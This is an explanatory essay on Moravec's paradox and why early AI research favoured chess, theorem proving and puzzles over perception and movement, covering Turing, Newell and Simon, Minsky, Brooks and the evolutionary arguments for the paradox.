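# Moravec's paradox and the bias towards intellectual tasks in early definitions of human-level AI

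## What Moravec's paradox claims

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find intellectually hard, such as chess and algebra, were easier to automate than perception and movement, which people find effortless. The best-known wording is from the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec wrote that getting computers to play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult is "comparatively easy", while giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility is "difficult or impossible".

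In the surrounding passage, which *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) quotes at length, Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s some creators of successful reasoning programs seemed to think robotics was doing badly because less able people had gone into it. That explanation became hard to believe as demonstrations accumulated, and Moravec attributed the difference to the tasks instead.

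Symbolic programs handled the tasks that Moravec's paradox describes as easy for computers. A symbolic program solves problems by applying explicit rules to symbols, often by searching through possible steps. Marvin Minsky's *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) gives the general form of one such rule: if what you have differs from what you want in a certain way, try a method that changes that kind of difference. In a checkers program, the symbols stand for pieces and squares, and the program tries sequences of legal moves and chooses those that lead to good positions. Checkers is a closed problem, meaning that its rules, possible moves and test of success are fully specified and nothing outside the game matters.

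A one-year-old's skills seem modest by comparison. Perception means working out what is there, and where it is, from raw signals such as the light that reaches an eye or a camera. Mobility means moving around among those things. Together with the use of the hands, they make up sensorimotor skill, the ability to perceive surroundings and control movement in response. An infant recognizes a parent across a dim room, crawls around a chair and closes a hand on a spoon, and no adult could write down the rules the infant follows. Good checkers programs took years of work, and Moravec called them "comparatively" easy because giving a robot these skills was much harder.

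Moravec's comparison is relevant to definitions of human-level AI, which is AI that matches people across a stated range of abilities, because those definitions differ on the range. The machines he described in 1988 were at adult level if the range included only puzzles and board games, but below the level of an infant if it also included seeing and walking.

### Statements before and after 1988

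Moravec had been making the point for a decade. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he wrote that computers were "at their worst trying to do the things most natural to humans", and listed seeing, hearing, language and common sense reasoning. By contrast, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, by then twenty years old, occasionally beat champions.

Minsky, who had worked on robots at MIT since the 1960s, used the word "paradox" six years before Moravec's book. He asked why AI programs had done grown-up things so long before childish ones. A program proved theorems in logic in 1956, another solved college calculus problems in 1961, and a third managed high-school algebra around 1965, but no program could handle stacking children's blocks until around 1970. His answer, which he called "a somewhat unexpected paradox", was that expert thinking is often simpler than a child's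 ordinary play. James Slagle's calculus program contained about 100 facts, while Terry Winograd's blocks program needed about a thousand fragments of knowledge, of more kinds and with more ways to combine them. Counting facts is a crude way to measure a program, and Minsky allowed that the rule had exceptions. His contrast also differed slightly from Moravec's, since it set expertise against common sense, and only partly against seeing and moving.

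The idea was already familiar five years before *Mind Children*, when Allen Newell (1983), who had helped write the 1956 logic program, called it a "myth" with a social origin. Researchers who built symbolic programs worked on games, theorems and puzzles. A separate group worked on recognizing characters, speech and images, tasks that the symbolic researchers considered intellectually shallow. According to Newell, the belief that higher reasoning was easy to automate, and that the abilities people share with animals were very hard to automate, arose in reaction to this disdain.

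Minsky returned to the idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986), in a section headed *Easy Things Are Hard*, which describes a robot that he and Seymour Papert built to stack blocks. The robot had a mechanical hand with touch sensors and a television camera. It needed programs to find the edges of blocks and to recognize its own hand. When those worked badly, the builders added programs that used the fingers to check the camera's results. Planning the tower raised problems no adult would notice, such as how to avoid taking the next block from the tower itself. Everyday problems of this sort turned out to be more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard. Minsky's well-known explanation for why this was surprising is that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best."

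The slogan for the paradox comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of easy problems were recognizing a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. From this he predicted that machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

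The name "Moravec's paradox" was in use by December 2010, when it appeared in the title of a short paper, *To study the phenomenon of the Moravec's Paradox* (2010). By then the idea had become loosely defined. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists carrying on a conversation among the hardest tasks for machines and translating between hundreds of languages among the easier ones. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) adds socializing and recognizing emotions to the hard tasks.

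### Three claims that share the name

People who invoke the paradox may be asserting any of three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

The computation claim is that perception and movement need far more computation than reasoning does. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* defines the paradox in this way, and it was Moravec's own main interest. His 1978 estimate shows how the argument runs. An efficient program on a typical computer of the time took about two minutes to simulate one basic operation of the retina, which makes thirty an hour. If the visual part of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does, it gets through the equivalent of 10,000 such operations a second. Moravec converted this to 3 million an hour and concluded that seeing programs ran 100,000 times slower than vertebrate vision. (The conversion contains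 a slip. Ten thousand a second is 36 million an hour, so on his own figures the gap was more than a millionfold.)

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gave a fuller comparison: an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person in arithmetic, about even in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable in perception and the control of movement. These figures depend on a large assumption, that a machine has to do roughly the work the nerve cells do. A method of seeing that needed less computation would shrink the gap without any change in the computer.

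The history claim is that researchers mechanized reasoning first. Minsky's dates support it, as does Moravec's recollection that in the early 1970s, reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Because the claim is about the past, later advances in robotics can't refute it. It also doesn't identify the cause. Reasoning may have come first because it takes less computation, or because the researchers who called their work AI mostly chose reasoning problems, as Newell's account suggests.

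The much broader inversion claim is that, across all tasks, the harder something is for people, the easier it is for machines, and vice versa. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan interprets the paradox this way and rejects the claim. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) comes close to asserting it, with locomotion as the example of what is easy for people and chess as the example of what is hard. Only the inversion claim would let anyone predict which abilities machines will acquire next from how hard people find them. Pinker's forecast about analysts and gardeners needs something like this claim, because a record of what happened up to 1994 would not have been enough to support the forecast.

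### A robot that plays chess

Moravec illustrated the difference in 1991 with chess. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level, among the top 100 players in the world, provided somebody typed in the moves. The best robot available for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

A chess robot therefore has to do two tasks. Choosing the move is a cognitive task, meaning that its inputs and outputs are information, so it could be done through a computer. Picking up the piece is a physical task, meaning that it requires moving or handling things in the world. The computation claim holds here if Moravec was right about how much computation seeing and grasping require. The history claim also holds, because computers reached grandmaster level at chess while robot arms were still clumsy.

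However, two jobs are too few to support a rule about all tasks. Suppose the robot must also keep count of the captured pieces using the list of moves, and carve a replacement for a lost knight from a block of wood.

| Task | For most people | For a machine in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a grandmaster's move | Hard | Easy |
| Pick up the piece | Easy | Hard |
| Count the captured pieces from the list of moves | Easy | Easy |
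| Carve a new knight by hand | Hard | Hard |

If we score each task 1 when it is hard and 0 when it is easy, the correlation between human and machine difficulty over the top two rows is −1, a perfect inverse relation. Over all four rows it is 0. The inversion claim therefore fails once the bottom two rows are included, although the computation and history claims remain as true of the chess move and the grasping as before.

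Narayanan gives examples that fit the two extra rows. Judging how bright an image is and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both people and machines, while predicting stock prices and reading undeciphered ancient scripts are hard for both. Whether any inverse relation between human and machine difficulty remains depends on how many such tasks there are and how to count them fairly.

The split inside the chess robot has also become less clear since 1991. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested robot policies, the programs that control a robot's movements, on tasks that require both handling objects and common sense. In one task, the robot had to pick up an object by a particular part. The success rate roughly doubled when the experimenters accepted a grip on any part, and they concluded that the policies could often grasp but failed at the reasoning. That is plausible, but accepting any grip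 also helps a robot that identifies the right part and misses it. Either way, the robots could often grasp the object and still fail the task, which makes them very different from the machine Moravec described.

### Why people call it a paradox

Computers can be good at chess and bad at seeing without any logical contradiction. Directly after the famous sentence stating the paradox, Moravec wrote that in hindsight "this dichotomy is not surprising", because evolution has had vastly longer to refine the senses than abstract thought.

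Moravec's paradox is surprising only if one assumes, usually without saying so, that a task that takes a person more effort must need more machinery. Chess takes effort and seeing takes none, so this assumption implies that machines would see before they could play chess. The opposite happened, so the assumption should be rejected. Mitchell counts it among four fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarizes a talk with the same title as her paper, and describes the mistake as treating what is subjectively difficult for us as difficult in some objective sense.

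Arithmetic takes people so much effort that they can easily overestimate how much computation it requires. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, a result dating from 1873, and an error spoiled every digit after the 527th. Moravec reports that in 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months of testing. Shanks's difficulty shows that people are poorly equipped for long multiplication, but it is little evidence of how much computation the digits require. People underestimate vision because, as Minsky explained, it takes an enormous amount of work that they don't notice doing.

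The same premise encourages a bias towards intellectual tasks, the habit of judging machine intelligence by reasoning problems alone. If chess sits near the top of a single scale of difficulty, a machine that plays it well should soon manage everything below it, so there is little reason to test those tasks separately. "Bias" here means a narrow focus rather than an error in thinking. Testing a machine on theorems makes sense if its purpose is to prove them. The focus becomes a problem when people treat the results as a measure of general intelligence, or build them into a definition of human-level AI without stating the range of tasks it covers.

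The habit has persisted beyond the symbolic programs. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that learned from data, beat the best human players at Go, its makers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging, and cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's counterexample of charades, a party game that requires acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking.

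## Chess, theorems and puzzles as the early measure of machine intelligence

Before any computer could play a full game of chess, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered giving a thinking machine a body and decided against it. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, he suggested replacing every part of a person with machinery, using television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, with an electronic brain to control them. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and Turing expected it to be a serious danger to the public there. He thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but far too slow and impractical.

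Turing proposed starting with a "brain" that had almost no body, and he listed five tasks it might attempt: games such as chess and poker, learning languages, translating them, cryptography, and mathematics. He favoured games and cryptography because they required little contact with the outside world. A chess machine only had to distinguish the positions on a specially made board and announce its moves. Mathematics was also suitable, except for branches that rely on diagrams. Turing thought learning a language would be the most impressive of the five because it is the most human, but it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement to be feasible.

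Two years later, Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made the separation of mind from body part of a test. In his imitation game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing counted it an advantage that the game draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He did not want to mark a machine down for failing to shine in beauty contests, or a man for losing a race against an airplane. The players could boast of their strength as much as they liked, but the questioner could not ask for a demonstration. His sample questions asked for a sonnet, a sum and a move in a chess endgame. (The answer to the sum, which comes after a pause of about 30 seconds, is wrong by 100. Fast and accurate arithmetic would give a machine away.)

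Turing left the body out of his test even though he thought that visual impressions probably took up most of the brain's storage, and the higher kinds of thinking only a very small fraction. Estimates of that storage ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, and he favored the lower values. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> digits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man. This figure is a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain. Turing had no measurements to support his guess, but it is an early form of Moravec's claim that reasoning takes much less computation than perception, made about memory instead of speed.

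Turing also suggested building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. He was not much concerned that the machine might have no legs or eyes, because he thought the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education needs only some form of two-way communication. But Keller could touch things and walk about, so her education does not show whether a mind could learn without a body. At the end of the paper, Turing wrote that many people would begin with a very abstract activity like chess, while others might give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought people should try both.

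### What the early programs did

The researchers who founded the field of artificial intelligence in the mid-1950s mostly began with abstract activities. Their first well-known success was the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe testing it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic.

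A proof in this system is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or a consequence of earlier lines under fixed rules. One of the first theorems in the book is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which means that any statement implying its own denial is false. The program can prove it in three steps.

1. It searches its stored axioms and theorems for one with a similar shape to the goal, and finds the axiom "(p or p) implies p".
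2. It puts not-p in place of p throughout, as the rules allow, and gets "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p".
3. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q". The program therefore rewrites "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p", and the line now matches the goal.

When no stored statement fits, the program works backwards. It searches for a theorem of the form "A implies the goal" and then tries to prove A, which may be easier. If it runs out of attempts, it stops without a proof.

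Newell and colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order, and let it keep each theorem it proved for later use. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each and a few in 15 to 45 minutes. They then removed the proved theorems from its memory and asked it to prove Theorem 2.12, which states that a statement implies the denial of its denial. The program had earlier proved this in about ten seconds, but now it failed. When they restored one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. They took this sensitivity to hints as evidence that the program resembled a human problem solver, but the evidence is weak because stored results would help almost any program that searches for proofs.

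History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that the program also found a new and better proof of Theorem 2.85, and ranks its theorem proving with a talented mathematician's. That ranking is too generous, because Newell and colleagues themselves put the problems at about the level of high-school geometry.

They also estimated that the main exhaustive method they had devised would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. A better method already existed, and Newell later acknowledged that a program by the logician Hao Wang, which used results from mathematical logic, performed much better than the Logic Theorist. Theorems in this part of logic can be identified mechanically. For example, a formula with three letters is a theorem exactly when it is true under all eight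 ways of making the letters true or false. A problem that required ingenuity from a student could therefore be routine for a machine with the right method.

Other programs of the period took on games, school mathematics and intelligence tests.

| Program | Task | Result | Form in which the machine received the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist (1956) | Theorems of logic | Proved 38 of 52 | Formulas |
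| Arthur Samuel's program (1959) | Checkers | Played better than Samuel after 8 to 10 hours of practice | Coded positions and moves |
| Herbert Gelernter's program (1959) | Plane geometry | About the pace of high-school students | Statements, with coordinates for the diagram |
| James Slagle's program (1961) | Integrals in calculus | Solved 84 of 86, most of them from MIT exams | Formulas |
| Thomas Evans's program (1964) | Analogies between figures | About the level of fifteen-year-olds | Lists of points, lines and curves |
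| Daniel Bobrow's program (1964) | Algebra word problems | Solved school problems in restricted English | Typed sentences |

Samuel's program had to search selectively. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey completed in 1960, Minsky estimated that a complete search would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> move choices in checkers and about 10<sup>120</sup> in chess. A computer made of all the particles in the galaxy could not have finished the chess search. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached, using features such as the number of pieces on each side. When looking further ahead gave a different score from its first estimate, it adjusted the weights of those features, and so improved with practice.

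Bobrow's program turned sentences into equations. In one problem, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 percent of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. The program treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as an unknown, calculated that 20 percent of 45 is 9, and doubled the square of 9 to get 162. It did this without any information about what a customer is, so it made mistakes that no child would make. For example, it treated "times" in the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication sign.

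Evans's program answered questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" Minsky and Papert (1972) summarize its method in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*. The program described A and C, for instance as a square below a circle. It changed the description of A until it matched B, described that change, and applied it to the description of C to look for a matching answer. If nothing matched well, it started again with different descriptions. Minsky and Papert recalled that the program's success surprised many people, who had assumed that such a simple scheme could not approach human performance. They also noted that it handled only one kind of problem and did not improve with experience, so it could not serve as a complete model of general intelligence.

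Researchers compared several of these programs with students. Slagle put his program at the level of a good college freshman. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), wrote that Gelernter's program worked at about the same pace as Brooklyn high-school students and made similar errors. Exams were useful because they supplied both the problems and a human score for comparison. But examiners assume that a student can see the page and understand everyday speech, and a machine at college level in calculus might be able to do neither. The same grade therefore implied much less about the machine's other abilities than about the student's.

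The last column of the table shows where people supplied the abilities that the programs lacked. Geometry and figure analogies are visual problems for a person, but Gelernter's program received its diagram as numbers and Evans's program received its figures as lists of lines. Solving the problems was still difficult after people had turned the pictures into symbols, but a student working from a printed page has to interpret the picture as well.

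### Why chess stood above the other tasks

Chess was the most admired of the early tasks. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a plan for a chess program in 1950 and gave four reasons for starting with the game: its rules and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor too difficult to play satisfactorily, people generally think that playing it well requires thinking, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. Only the third reason concerns thought, and Shannon based it on common opinion.

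In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Newell, Shaw and Simon called chess the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that with a successful chess machine "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The argument is that people have to think to play chess well, so a machine that played well would have to reproduce whatever thinking consists of. This follows only if there is no other way to play well.

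By 1975, as Newell records, highly successful chess programs were playing in another way, examining a million positions for each move in tournaments, which no person could do. They used the search methods of early AI, but on a scale that made their play very different from a person's. Their strength was therefore poor evidence about the core of human thought, though it was good evidence about chess. The word "seem" in the 1958 claim shows some caution, and nobody at the time had a strong chess program to test the claim.

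### Did the pioneers think perception was easy?

According to a common account of this period, the founders of AI believed that they had solved the hard problems and that machines would soon be able to see and move. This account combines the belief that perception is not very intellectual with the belief that it is easy to build into a machine. People can hold the first belief without the second, just as they can think digestion unintelligent without thinking a stomach would be easy to build.

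Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist often cited for this account, wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that early AI research characterized intelligence as "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging". His examples were chess, theorems, symbolic integration and complicated algebra problems. Researchers did not think it took intelligence to do what children of four or five do without effort, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair or finding the way from the bedroom to the living room.

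Brooks's remark fits well with the claim Newell, Shaw and Simon made for chess, if it is read as a description of what carried prestige. It fits the full list of programs less well, because scientists do not find high-school geometry and algebra word problems challenging. Brooks was also looking back after a career spent building robots in opposition to the older approach. Even if he was right about which abilities counted as intelligence, this would not show that anyone expected the others to be easy to automate.

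The Summer Vision Project is stronger evidence that they did. In July 1966 Seymour Papert wrote a memo at MIT assigning the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". The programs were to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and confusion, describe the regions, and then name the objects by matching them against a known vocabulary. The July scenes would contain balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on plain backgrounds. In August the group would move on to objects with patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette pack, and then to things like tools and cups.

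Papert's memo divided the summer's work among a group, restricted the scenes, and promised only part of a visual system, although a popular retelling has the laboratory assigning all of vision to one undergraduate. He had some reason for confidence, because Lawrence Roberts had recently written a program that recognized solid blocks in photographs. But Papert seriously underestimated the difficulty. His schedule went from bricks in July to cups and tools in August, and computers did not reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until about half a century later.

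The clearest evidence against the common account comes from Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes at length from Simon's 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. Simon thought it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem solving and information handling within a decade, but "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". He listed three areas in which people kept their greatest advantage over machines: solving problems flexibly, using the senses and hands flexibly, and walking over rough ground to wherever those abilities were needed. He expected people to lose their advantage in problem solving first.

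Simon argued, partly on economic grounds, that machines would take the jobs in which they had the largest relative advantage, even if they could do every job better than a person. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, the share of bookkeepers in the workforce would fall and the share of stenographers would rise. On this reasoning, the jobs left to people are the ones machines are relatively worst at, though machines may still be able to do them.

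In the same essay, Simon also made a forecast that fits the common account. He predicted that in much less than twenty-five years it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations", some of which need eyes and hands. In 1965 he extended this to any work a man can do, within twenty years. Simon therefore put reasoning and perception in the order that Moravec later described, but he greatly underestimated how long both would take.

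The plan for the Summer Vision Project shows that early researchers expected quick progress on a restricted version of vision. It does not show that they thought vision was easier than chess, because they were overoptimistic about reasoning as well. Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

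Newell also provides evidence against the account. He dates the "myth" that reasoning was easy to automate and perception very hard to between 1955 and 1965, and says that those who accepted it considered recognition the foundation of intelligence and problem solving an addition to it. Some people were therefore already arguing that perception was the harder and deeper problem while researchers were writing the first reasoning programs. The symbolic researchers' disdain for recognition tasks is the first of the two beliefs, and Newell does not report that they thought recognition would be easy.

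Newell warns readers that he was a partisan in some of this history, and the warning applies here because he had spent his career on problem solving. Calling the opposing view a myth does not refute it, and his chapter describes how the belief spread but does not compare how hard the two kinds of task were. The chapter is good evidence that the founders knew of the belief, but it does little to show that the belief was wrong.

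The sources support a narrower account than the usual one. The symbolic researchers did not regard perception as much of an intellectual achievement, and at least one laboratory badly underestimated its difficulty. Turing and Simon both thought perception was the larger problem, but neither persuaded the field to start with it.

### Why researchers chose these tasks

Brooks's remark suggests that the explanation is prestige, and the researchers' writing at the time gives this some support. Prestige explains why a machine that played chess counted as progress towards intelligence while a machine that read printed letters did not. It explains less about how researchers picked particular problems. Turing set aside his favorite, learning a language. In the mid-1960s, researchers took up the monkey-and-bananas problem, a small exercise about reaching food, even though nobody admired it.

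Convenience mattered more at the start. Newell and colleagues ran the Logic Theorist on the JOHNNIAC, a computer that performed about 15,000 operations a second. Its fast memory held 4,096 words of 40 binary digits each, and a slower magnetic drum held 9,216 more, for a total of about 67 kilobytes. A chess position fits in seven of those words if four binary digits record what stands on each of the 64 squares. A single black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 points, with 256 shades of gray, would have filled nearly the entire memory. Performing one operation on each point would have taken more than four seconds, and a robot needs many pictures and many operations.

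Closed problems were also convenient because a program could check whether it had solved them, while no comparable test existed for whether it had understood a room. Minsky wrote that most of the experimental work he surveyed dealt with problems that came with a test of success.

According to Langlois, Simon's 1960 essay argued that one can cope with an unpredictable environment either by building a flexible machine or by simplifying the environment until an inflexible one will do. Langlois's example is the railroad, where engineers leveled the ground and laid tracks because a locomotive could not climb over rocks. Chess is already a simplified environment, in which no piece is half on a square and the light never changes. A program that plays chess well has dealt with a great many possible positions, but with none of the variation found in camera images of an ordinary room.

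Convenience cannot be the whole explanation, because other researchers were working on perception with the same generation of equipment. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognize letters, took its input from an array of 400 photoelectric cells. Minsky himself made pattern recognition one of the five main areas of his survey, and described how a program could read a printed letter by adjusting its size and position and comparing it with a stored model. But he mainly wanted pattern recognition as a way to reduce search, since a problem-solving program has to recognize what kind of problem it has been given before it can choose a method.

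The symbolic researchers treated perception as secondary because they held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules, whatever the symbols stand for and whatever machine or brain manipulates them. Newell and colleagues divided an organism into receptors that take in signals, effectors that act, and a control system that joins the two. Their theory dealt almost entirely with the control system and, in their words, "avoids most questions of sensory and motor activities". It is reasonable to limit a theory this way, but someone who forgets the limit may wrongly conclude that a program with a good control system is most of the way to a complete mind.

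The theory also determined which tasks looked promising. Newell observes that the symbolic researchers and the recognition researchers each worked on the tasks their kind of system handled most easily. The recognition researchers built their systems around continuous quantities, such as the strength of a signal. The symbolic researchers were proud that their programs contained no multiplications, at a time when people measured a computation by the number of multiplications it needed. The two groups attended the same conferences until the early 1960s. Then the recognition researchers settled mainly in electrical engineering departments and the symbolic researchers in computer science. By 1971, the main international AI conference had decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition.

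The three explanations account for different parts of the history. Convenience best explains why people began with these tasks, since Turing and Shannon gave practical reasons for them before the symbolic theory of thought had taken shape. The theory explains why the symbolic researchers stayed with these tasks while others were building machines to read letters. Prestige explains why people went on to treat a program that played chess as having the core of intelligence, which is the step that matters most for definitions of human-level AI. The small memory of early computers could not have justified that step, and nor could a theory that left out the senses.

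### The move away from games and theorems

The choice of tasks began to change in the mid-1960s. According to Newell, vision returned to AI in 1965, when Roberts published his work on blocks. Earlier recognition programs had mostly attached one label to one object. Roberts's program had to divide a scene into parts and describe how they fitted together, and symbolic programs were good at building descriptions. MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute then started large robotics projects that joined cameras to mechanical arms.

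Researchers had also begun to worry that their programs were powerful but narrow. According to Newell, the typical early program did one difficult task and had no common sense. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had raised the problem in 1959. From the mid-1960s, many researchers turned to small problems about everyday situations. These problems would have seemed insignificant a few years earlier.

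By 1972 the MIT laboratory had explicitly moved away from puzzles, games and theorem proving, the traditional subjects for studying intelligence. Minsky and Papert reported that its two main subjects were now a world of children's blocks, which a robot could see and handle, and a world of children's stories. They considered both better suited to the study of intelligence. They also argued that there was little merit in the old practice of treating perception as separate from other kinds of thought, and that any serious theory of vision should make it possible to build a machine that sees.

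Minsky and Papert's own theory of vision relied on symbols. They proposed that people see by forming descriptions made of named parts and relations, much as Evans's program described its figures. One piece of evidence came from a five-year-old boy they asked to draw a cube. He drew five square faces, with one in the middle touching the other four, and explained that you can't see the sixth. When they showed him the slanted drawing that adults prefer, he said it was no good because "cubes aren't slanted". They pointed out that his drawing preserved more of a cube's real properties, such as square faces and right angles, and concluded that he was working from a description of the cube and not from an image.

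The drawing is better evidence of what the boy knew about cubes than of how he saw them. He must have recognized cubes, from many angles and in different light, before he had anything to describe. Minsky and Papert conceded that it would be hard to test directly whether brains use symbolic descriptions. Their laboratory had switched from chess to blocks on a table, but its researchers still expected the same kind of program to explain both.

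## The evolutionary explanation and its objections

Moravec thought the evolution of the human brain explained why computers could play chess before they could stack blocks. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is a new trick, "perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He argued that people see and move so well that they make it look easy, and that abstract thought seems difficult only because they have not yet mastered it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador quotes the passage in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) to support a similar view, while Narayanan quotes it in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* to dispute it.

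Written out as an argument, the explanation has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Perception and movement are far older than abstract thought, so natural selection has optimized them for far longer.
2. The longer natural selection has optimized a skill, the harder that skill is to reproduce in a machine.
3. Old skills run unconsciously, and so they feel easy.
4. Therefore, skills that feel easy are hard to build.

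The conclusion does not quite follow, because a skill can feel easy without being old. A literate adult reads a street sign without effort, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, and practice made reading automatic. Machines now read print very well. The premises support only the narrower conclusion that old skills are hard to build and feel easy. This would explain why chess programs came before block-stacking robots, but it does not provide the general rule about tasks that the inversion claim needs.

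Moravec (1984) had made part of the argument earlier in *Robots That Rove*, where he held that intelligence follows from mobility, because an animal that moves around keeps meeting new situations and can die from a wrong response. Plants stay in one place and show no sign of intelligence. Octopuses and vertebrates both developed large brains and good eyes, although their last common ancestor lived before either brains or eyes existed. Moravec concluded that mobile robots were the most likely route to common sense in machines.

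### Brooks's timeline

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks used the history of life to argue about what AI researchers should build first. The dates below are his. The last column shows how much of the time since the first cells had passed by each date.

| Event | Years ago | Time already passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | 0% |
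| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion | 29% |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 84% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 93% |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 99.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 99.9% |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | 99.9995% |
| Writing | under 5,000 | 99.9999% |

(Several of Brooks's dates are wrong. He put the first dinosaurs at 330 million years ago, for instance, about 100 million years too early. Corrections of this size do not change the pattern.)

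Brooks concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason "are all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and to sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. His conclusion combines two claims, that sensing and acting are harder to build than reasoning, and that reasoning depends on them.

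The time that evolution took is weak evidence for both claims. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, remarked that most of evolution's time had apparently passed at the lower levels, perhaps even in bacteria-like cells that had not yet developed sex. He was writing mostly about how much computing power AI needs, but his remark applies equally to Brooks's argument. By Brooks's dates, 84 percent of the time had passed before fish appeared. If time measured difficulty, the hardest step would have been making a complex cell, which robots do not need.

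Brooks's argument looks stronger if we count from the first vertebrates, since sensing and moving then had about 550 million years to develop, compared with 5,000 for writing. But the time evolution takes to produce an ability depends on luck and usefulness as well as on difficulty. Many species have sensed and moved for hundreds of millions of years, and only one lineage developed mathematics. If reasoning were simple to add to an animal that can see and walk, one would expect it to have evolved more often, as good eyes did in Moravec's example of the octopus. Brooks could reply that reasoning is simple but seldom useful enough to justify a large brain. In that case, reasoning evolved late because it was seldom worth having, and the timeline is not evidence of how hard it is to build.

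The last rows of the table have a different problem, which is that people taught each other agriculture, writing and expert knowledge, and 5,000 years is only about 200 human generations. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) pointed out that culture transmits information much faster than genes do. He suggested that this might explain why people developed higher mental skills so quickly compared with the time movement took to evolve. On this view, reasoning advanced quickly because each generation started with what the previous one had learned, so the speed of the advance is poor evidence that reasoning is simple.

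### From soda cans to making tea

Brooks tested his view by building robots such as Herbert, which wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its modules worked together without sending each other messages. For example, one program lined the robot up with a can, and the arm's programs began to reach when they detected that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between them, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. It had no stored model of the room, because Brooks held that "the world is its own best model" and that a robot only needs to sense it often enough.

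Kirsh accepted that a robot could do a lot in this way. He compared it to doing a jigsaw puzzle, where a player who looks carefully can place each piece without planning ahead, since a correct piece never gets in the way of a later one. But he was not convinced that success at wandering, avoiding obstacles and following corridors showed the way to human thought. He listed five kinds of activity that a creature cannot manage using only what it perceives at the moment:

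- dealing with others, whose behavior it has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the range of its senses
- following advice or a recipe, which somebody else wrote from another point of view
- solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper will wrap a package
- creative activities, such as conversation and music

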